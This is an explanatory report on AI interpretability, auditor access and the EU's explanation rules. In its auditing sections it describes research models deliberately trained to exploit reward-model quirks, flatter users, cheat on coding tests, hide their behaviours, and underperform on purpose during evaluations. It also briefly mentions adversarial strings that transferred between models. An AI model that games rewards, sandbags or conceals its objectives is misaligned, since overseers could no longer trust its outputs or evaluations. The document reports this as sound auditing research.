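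Lanham and colleagues measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with written reasoning than without it. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models also relied less on their written reasoning, and models of every size relied on it less when the problems were easier. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a less capable model.

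This is the best-known evidence that larger models' written reasoning reveals less about how they reach their answers, but the measure has problems. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, so its answers will seem not to depend on what it writes. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on other models and corrected for such biases. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports that small models looked much less unfaithful after the correction, and that the corrected measure followed accuracy so closely that it may partly measure ability.

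An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the reasoning is false. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 can still write out a correct derivation. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be faithful, though they see less reason to trust it.

### Answers that show up in the activations first

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a model's written reasoning with its activations. They trained probes to predict from the activations which of four options the model would eventually choose, and had another language model read the reasoning so far and judge whether it had indicated an answer.

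On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the model's choice long before the text revealed it. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe was more than 90 percent confident of the final choice from the start. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent throughout.

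On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the probes instead began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the text and the probes improved at nearly the same rate, while for GPT-OSS-120B the probes stayed further ahead of the text. Some of the reasoning on MMLU was informative too. On a question about Python, the probe predicted one answer until the text mentioned a difference between two versions of the language, and then both switched to another answer. Reversals in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning were about half as common, per step, in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

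The researchers also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, probes at the start of the reasoning generally predicted the answer more accurately in larger models, though results were similar for the three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. This fits Lanham and colleagues' result, because a large model may simply recall an answer that a small one has to work out. It is weaker evidence that the later text is only for show, because a probe that predicts the answer shows that the activations contain a strong leaning, which later reasoning can overturn, as the Python example shows.

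### Tasks that need the written steps

Most of these experiments used questions that a large model can often answer without writing anything first. But some tasks require more consecutive steps than a model can perform while producing one token. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the lower ones only as a token that the model writes and then reads back, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text.

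Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this argument. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point, such as a token, and the next. Operations that can run side by side count once. Multiplying four pairs of numbers takes one step, and adding the four results takes two, because the computer can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated these upper limits:

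| Model | Maximum opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Widening a layer or adding experts mostly adds work that can run in parallel. Lengthening the text also adds little depth. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps.

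These limits are far above what models manage in practice. Xin asked 25 open-weight models to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C and D, and the first instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2. The correct state is then B, A, C, D. Xin replaced a state like this in the model's written working with a wrong one, such as D, A, C, B, and let the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3, a model that relies on the text will write D, C, A, B, while one that has tracked the letters internally could write the correct state, B, C, A, D.

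The results for one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen3, were:

| Parameters | Correct without written steps, two swaps | Correct without written steps, four or more swaps | Followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7% | 4.3% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.3% | 5.0% | 85.4% |
| 4 billion | 46.3% | 4.8% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 5.1% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.6% |

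Guessing gives the right order 4.2 percent of the time, so no model could handle four swaps without writing them down, not even Gemma 3 12B with its limit of 8,754 operations. Larger models relied more on the steps they wrote. Part of this difference is due to ability, because a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an altered step either. But even on problems where the smallest Qwen3 model had made no mistakes before the alteration, it followed the altered step only 44 percent of the time.

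Xin's result and Lanham and colleagues' are compatible if a model's reliance on its written steps depends on how hard the task is for that model. The steps are part of the computation when the model can't answer without them, but it can ignore them when it can, and a larger model can do this on more questions. The column for two swaps shows this effect of size, as the larger models increasingly manage without the text. Xin expects reliance on such short chains to fall eventually.

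The experiment covers only one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Xin switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly criticizes tests in which the right answer about faithfulness is known, because they remain tied to particular tasks and may not apply elsewhere.

In 2023, GPT-4 also needed written steps to answer some questions correctly. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, its error rate fell to zero on the senator questions and to 10 percent or less on the prime-number questions. Its written reasoning was still sometimes invalid, even when the answer was right.

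### Whether scale hides reasoning

There is good evidence that, for a fixed question, a larger model's written reasoning tells a reader less about how it reached its answer, because larger models can answer more questions without the written steps. But people also give larger models harder work, and the amount of reasoning a model can do between two tokens has grown much more slowly than parameter counts. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that this amount grows mostly with the number of layers. GPT-3 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same number of layers, despite their very different sizes. (The number of layers is only a rough guide, because many of Kimi K3's layers keep a running summary of the text, and some designs of that kind allow longer hidden computations.) Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who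 put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A model's design could matter far more than its size. Some experimental models feed their activations directly back into the network without turning them into words, so long chains of reasoning never appear as text. Sheffield and colleagues expect such designs to greatly increase hidden depth, even in a model with no more parameters than today's.

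Training also affects whether a model needs its written steps, though the evidence conflicts. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) finds that neither total nor active parameters predict this need, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the best predictor in its sample. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did better on its measure than DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion. Among Qwen3 models that could do the task, Xin found almost no difference before and after later training, but did not test models in a reasoning mode. Training can also make the text harder to read. A model may have to write down its intermediate results, but the argument about depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow what it writes.

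Even when a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, they may leave out things that affected the answer. Favouring the option that a professor recommends takes very little computation, so a model with 7 billion parameters can do it without writing it down as easily as one with 685 billion. Someone who reads the reasoning has a fair chance of finding the wrong step in a long calculation, but can't rule out the influence of a hint or an applicant's postcode just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

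## What auditors can check with different kinds of access

An auditor who suspects that a bank's model uses applicants' postcodes needs more evidence than the model's written reasoning. The evidence the auditor can collect depends on the access the model's owner allows.

### Five kinds of access

With query access, an auditor can send the bank's model the same application twice, changing only the postcode. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair with different decisions proves that the postcode can affect the decision. Showing that it rarely does takes many pairs. Suppose the auditor tests 3,000 real applications chosen at random, and changing the postcode never alters the decision. If it altered one decision in a thousand, the auditor would find no changes only about 5 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But the auditor learns little about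 unusual applications, which the sample may not contain.

Output probabilities can reveal effects that don't change the model's decision. If changing the postcode on an application lowers the probability of approval from 90 to 60 percent, the model may still approve both versions, and an auditor who sees only the decisions will miss the effect.

Weight access lets an auditor read activations, switch off parts of the network and calculate how each part affects the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for examples of pandering, but one with weight access can also train a classifier to detect from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is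 less likely to treat the two groups differently, though a simple classifier may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. A successful classifier wouldn't prove pandering, because a network can represent information without using it.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples, can uncover abilities it doesn't normally display. For example, a model might decline to guess applicants' ethnicity from their names. If it guesses well after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, it probably already had the ability. If it needs thousands, the fine-tuning may have taught it the ability.

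With access to training data and internal documents, an auditor can investigate how the bank developed the model. The auditor might find that the bank trained it on the decisions of biased loan officers, or that staff found the postcode problem and released the model anyway. The auditor could not learn from the parameters alone that staff knew about the problem.

Casper and colleagues call query access "black-box" and weight access, including the ability to fine-tune, "white-box". Access to partial internal information, such as output probabilities, is "grey-box", and access to data and documents is "outside-the-box". One kind of access doesn't always include another. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API without showing them any weights, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights may know nothing about its training data.

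### What outsiders could do with the three networks

| Access | MobileNetV2 | GPT-4, before its withdrawal | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Anyone | OpenAI's customers | Anyone |
| Output probabilities | All 1,000 labels | A few of the likeliest tokens | All tokens |
| Weights and activations | Anyone | OpenAI only | Anyone with the hardware |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone | OpenAI and selected customers | Anyone with the hardware |
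| Training data | Researchers can download ImageNet | OpenAI only | Not part of the download |

MobileNetV2 runs on a phone, so auditing it mainly takes time. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of parameters would fill nearly five and a half of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. The minimum of eight chips leaves about 740 gigabytes for working data. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost about $29,000 a month, and the 64 suggested in Mozilla's report about $230,000.

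To study a model's internal activity, auditors need room to store recordings of it as well as the hardware to run the model. Each of Kimi K3's 93 layers passes on 7,168 numbers per token. Recording them at two bytes each takes 1.3 megabytes per token, so recordings for a million tokens, or roughly eight novels, would take up nearly as much space as the model.

Fine-tuning every parameter is even harder. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store its value, the direction in which to change it and some running averages. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that is 45 terabytes, which would fill at least 156 of these chips. Auditors can avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of extra ones.

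A government or a large company could afford all of this, but most university laboratories could not. Kimi K3's size therefore limits who can inspect it, even though Moonshot has published its parameters.

### The argument against query-only audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on queries and limited documentation, as far as the public knew. They argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit, for several reasons. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also test the model together with any filters around it, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer. Queries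 can also reveal a fault without showing its cause, which makes it harder to fix.

Access to a model's weights helps auditors find failures they would be unlikely to think of. They can adapt the calculus behind feature visualisation to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, which for language models are often strings that look like gibberish. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by searching open-weight models this way, and also worked on the closed models. Auditors without GPT-4's weights could borrow such attacks, but they might miss weaknesses specific to GPT-4.

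*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access. Queries work on any kind of model, test the particular system being audited, and show how it would behave in use. For example, a bank's customers deal with the whole service, including its filters, so an auditor who studied only the weights could miss a fault in how the bank set it up. Query access also carries less risk than stronger forms of access.

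The main risk is a leak, which could cost a developer its trade secrets and put a dangerous model in the wrong hands. Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards:

- a special interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the developer's computers without copying the parameters;
- secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites;
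- contracts and laws like those that bind financial auditors.

They argue that these could reduce the risk to about the level that employees already pose, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. The interface is the least developed of the three. An auditor could reconstruct the parameters from some combinations of weights and activations that look harmless, so somebody would have to decide which requests to allow.

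Another objection is that auditors would gain little from access to the weights, because the tools for examining a model's internals are still too weak. More access can even make an audit worse if auditors spend their limited time on false leads, although in principle they can ignore whatever doesn't help.

### Teams looking for a hidden objective

Anthropic tested this in a 2025 exercise, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a version of Claude to exploit the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then looked for the model's objective without knowing how Anthropic had trained it.

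The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which had only query access, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysed the training data, which included documents describing the quirks.

This result supports giving auditors more than query access, but it doesn't show that they need the weights. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and a team with the data but not the weights might have succeeded. With only four teams and one model, luck could also have affected the outcome.

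### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Outside methods did better in a much larger comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviours included flattering the user and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained each model in one of two ways not to admit to it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

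The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | Queries | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | Queries | 53.2% |
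| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | Queries | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Queries | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. The techniques led to a large improvement with the helper and none without it, because the agent often used them badly or not at all by itself. These techniques count as query access, but some require more control over the input format than ordinary chat services give users.

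Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, five of these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. In one such model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with two of the query tools that used a helper. On models with the stronger training, the inside tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

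Pushing the activations towards honesty did the most harm, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sometimes a tool that looked inside the model produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the tests. The autoencoder picked out features for the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

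Raw text continuation, the best outside tool, also had an advantage here. It succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, perhaps because it prompted them to reproduce similar documents. Its average over all four groups was 58.0 percent, so its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31 percent. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

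Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident during training. The test also measures how well one AI agent uses each tool, so a more capable agent, or a person with more time, might get more out of the tools that look inside the model. Still, the test provides little evidence that weight access by itself makes an audit much more likely to succeed.

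### Models that underperform on purpose

In an auditing game at the UK's AI Security Institute, tools that examine a model's internals had mixed results, and fine-tuning did better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team prepared five models, also based on Llama 3.3 70B, including some prepared to perform below their ability during tests. The other team had to identify which models were underperforming.

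In the first phase, the auditors could use queries and activations but could not train the models. After 160 hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly accused all three honest ones. Probes on the activations gave better evidence than the models' answers, but they also raised false alarms because the first team had given some honest models odd habits to confuse the auditors.

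In the second phase the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning was more useful for showing what a model could do than for proving that it had hidden the ability.

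Taylor and colleagues stress that the game is too small to yield reliable success rates. The auditors also faced determined opponents, so the game is a better guide to deliberate concealment than to ordinary faults.

Neither exercise tested how audits change with size, since both used models with 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Some questions about AI are also about the company, and auditors need company records to answer them because a model's weights don't contain the information. In November 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

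*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They saw test results for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Inside access changed the estimate because METR could include models that Anthropic had not yet released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is why METR's calculation gave 1.9 times, while an earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7.

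In return for access, METR let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. The cuts also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

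In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redactions were made because the evidence was commercially sensitive and because publishing it could have shown competitors how to speed up too. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

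Redactions can be less extensive than this. In a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, which it could perhaps discuss without revealing how to build a better model.

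Auditors with access to a company's evidence can also check whether it supports the company's conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey on AI use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The evaluators don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, so they may not know how many layers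 or parameters the models have. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of its three levels need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, so some experts doubt that the evaluators are independent.

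### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act makes some of this access a legal requirement. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, training data, computing power and energy consumption. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter document, which must also cover the architecture and number of parameters. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

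These rules would not have ended public guessing about GPT-4's size. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 before that deadline. Even for a new model, the developer reports the parameter count to regulators and business customers, so outsiders may still have to rely on leaks and trivia tests.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either document if they publish the parameters and describe the architecture. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens of training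 text.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. The Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act doesn't mention weights in that passage, but the wording seems broad enough to include them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

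The Act also uses size to help identify general-purpose models. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the binding articles, treats a model as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next token of a text. MobileNetV2 meets neither condition, since it has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on data that people labelled. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and every published estimate of GPT-4's size is in the hundreds of billions or more. The Act uses the billion-parameter threshold as a sign of how many different tasks a model can do, not as a measure of how hard the model is to understand.

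### What would remain with full access

If OpenAI published GPT-4's weights, anyone could count its parameters and settle the dispute over its size. With the training data as well, researchers could check whether a test question had appeared in it. With OpenAI's internal documents, they could learn which faults the company knew about before release. The only obstacle in these cases is a decision to withhold information, which the owner or a regulator could quickly reverse.

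Other questions would remain unanswered, as they have for MobileNetV2. In the auditing exercises, the researchers could inspect every part of the 70-billion-parameter models, yet the auditors often missed deliberately planted behaviours. Proving that a model has no hidden behaviour is harder than finding one, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

Developers have the same difficulty with their own models, as Anthropic has found in trying to trace Claude's answers. Company records can also be hard to interpret. According to Infobae, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what some of the evidence on Anthropic's rate of progress meant.

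## What explanations give users

Users usually have one decision to question, little time, and no access beyond what the model's owner shows them. Someone refused a loan, for example, can't send the bank's model 3,000 test applications. Users want to know whether to believe an output or challenge it, and explanations help with this less than one might expect, even when the model is very simple and the explanation is exactly right.

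### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a linear formula's help. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone who had a formula saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

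In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the formula would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no formula. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. The paper's test statistics imply a large advantage, about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet on ordinary apartments these people followed the formula no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box. Copying the formula would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate than they were.

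The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and rose to about 0.3 when 750 other people did the task with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

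Information overload probably explains why people who saw the formula's coefficients were worse at catching its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between them and people who didn't see the coefficients. In the third, people priced every apartment before they heard about the formula, and those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. So seeing how a model works doesn't have to make people worse at catching its errors. Paying attention to the apartment helped, and the coefficients seem to have distracted people from it.

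The participants were laypeople on a flat fee, and a professional valuer might make better use of the coefficients.

### Whether size matters to a user

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the formula's predictions, strayed furthest from them, and made the largest errors on price. If eight numbers are too many, a network with 3.5 million parameters is no more readable to a user than one with a trillion. Most users also lack the training to read the code, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy.

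A model's size can affect users indirectly. MobileNetV2 is small enough to run on a phone, so someone using it to classify a mole can photograph the mole again in different light and see whether the label changes. A chatbot's user can rephrase a question, but the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. The larger model also produces pages of text, which take longer to check than a label.

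### A phone app with a heat map

Suppose a laboratory technician photographs a microscope slide with an app built on MobileNetV2, and the app displays the name of a bacterial species and a heat map. If the map is brightest over a scratch on the glass, the technician has a good reason to distrust the label. If it is brightest over the bacteria, the technician learns much less, because the map shows which part of the image influenced the label but not which features of the bacteria did.

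In MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working*, the computer scientist Yilun Zhou says that a heat map can reveal faults like the scratch, but that users can't tell whether the map is correct. To check it, they would have to compare it with how the model actually works, which they were relying on the map to show them.

Experiments on heat maps have had mixed results. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that the maps sometimes helped people, more often had no effect, and in a fair number of cases led to worse performance. The maps tended to make people assume the network was right, even when it was wrong or unsure.

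*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) measures the effect of heat maps separately from the effect of the network's answer. People judged ImageNet photographs together with a classifier. When they saw its label and confidence, the team was right 84.79 percent of the time, about four percentage points more often than the classifier alone. When they also saw a heat map, the advantage was six to eight points, so the map added roughly two to four. But one of the three kinds of map came from a program that outlines the main object in a photograph without using the classifier, so those maps could not have helped by explaining the classifier's decision.

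Showing people three similar example photographs was consistently among the most effective methods. The technician's app could likewise show three similar slides of known species for the technician to compare by eye.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons gained more from a network's prediction than from its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map explaining it. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31 percent of the time.

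Two experiments on melanoma, a skin cancer, got different results on whether explanations make doctors' diagnoses more accurate. Both used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the network's answers raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent, and adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Explanations plausibly give a small benefit on average, but an individual doctor can't count on improving.

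People using a skin app at home are in a weaker position, because they don't know what melanoma looks like. Most participants in the ImageNet experiment similarly couldn't tell dog breeds apart, and when the photographs showed dogs, people working with the classifier did worse than the classifier alone.

### A chatbot that explains its own answer

A chatbot's explanation is easier to read than a heat map and seems to directly explain why the model gave its answer. But GPT-4's more convincing explanations were hardly more useful for predicting its other answers than its less convincing ones. Users also usually read only the final answer, which often omits influences mentioned in the reasoning.

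Studies of heat maps and apartment prices only partly show how people treat fluent text, but the same danger seems likely. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health care, told MIT News that explanations make both experts and non-experts overconfident in a system's advice.

An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its answer can still help users check the answer. GPT-4's false factorisation of 9,677 didn't show how it had reached its answer, but anyone with a calculator could use it to find the mistake. Similarly, if a chatbot advises against taking two medicines together and names the interaction, a pharmacist can look it up.

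Users can check whether an answer is right by verifying the facts in its explanation, but this doesn't show whether the model treated them fairly. A rejected job applicant can confirm that they lack a certificate the chatbot mentioned and still not know whether the model would have overlooked the missing certificate for someone with a different name.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

In the best-known EU case on this, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, it had also given her a score that indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

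An expert appointed by that court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The Court suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

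A company can give that kind of explanation for a model of any size, because it only has to change the input and run the model again. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision can be extremely hard for a network with many inputs, but an application form has few. With 20 yes-or-no answers, there are only 1,350 ways to change one, two or three of them, and a computer can try them all.

An explanation can be true and still leave out what matters most. Suppose a bank would have approved an applicant with €200 more income a month, or with the same income and a different postcode. A letter that mentions only the income is accurate, but it omits the postcode, which is the reason the applicant would want to contest.

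The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful, not just plausible. CK could not have checked whether it was faithful herself. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

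The right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt its effectiveness, partly because so many decisions fall outside it. A bank might not have to give an explanation if its staff make the final decision with a model's advice.

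Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives the person a right to an explanation (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

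The Act's Annex III lists the systems concerned, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, public benefits and emergency triage, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 excludes one category in the annex, critical infrastructure. An ordinary app that labels moles or bacteria is not on the list. Article 86 also does not help someone who only asks a chatbot for advice, because no organisation has made a decision about them.

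Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since August 2, 2026, but amendments passed in July 2026 delayed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right takes effect on the later date. Some people will have to wait longer because, under the amended text in *AI Act Documents*, systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

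An employer may also lack the information it needs to explain a decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information about a language model passes from its developer to a software company, then to the employer, and finally to the applicant. If the developer discloses little, the employer can't supply what is missing. The employer could prompt the model to explain a rejection and forward the output, but that explanation might not describe what led to the rejection.

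### Error rates, checks and appeals

A tested error rate is often more useful than an explanation to a user deciding whether to trust an output, as long as the rate answers the user's question. Suppose a skin app detects 90 percent of melanomas and clears 90 percent of harmless moles, and one in 100 moles that people photograph is a melanoma. Out of 10,000 moles, the app will flag 90 of the 100 melanomas and 990 of the 9,900 harmless moles. Only about 8 percent of its warnings will be right and about one in 900 of its all-clears will be wrong, and the user could not learn either figure from a heat map.

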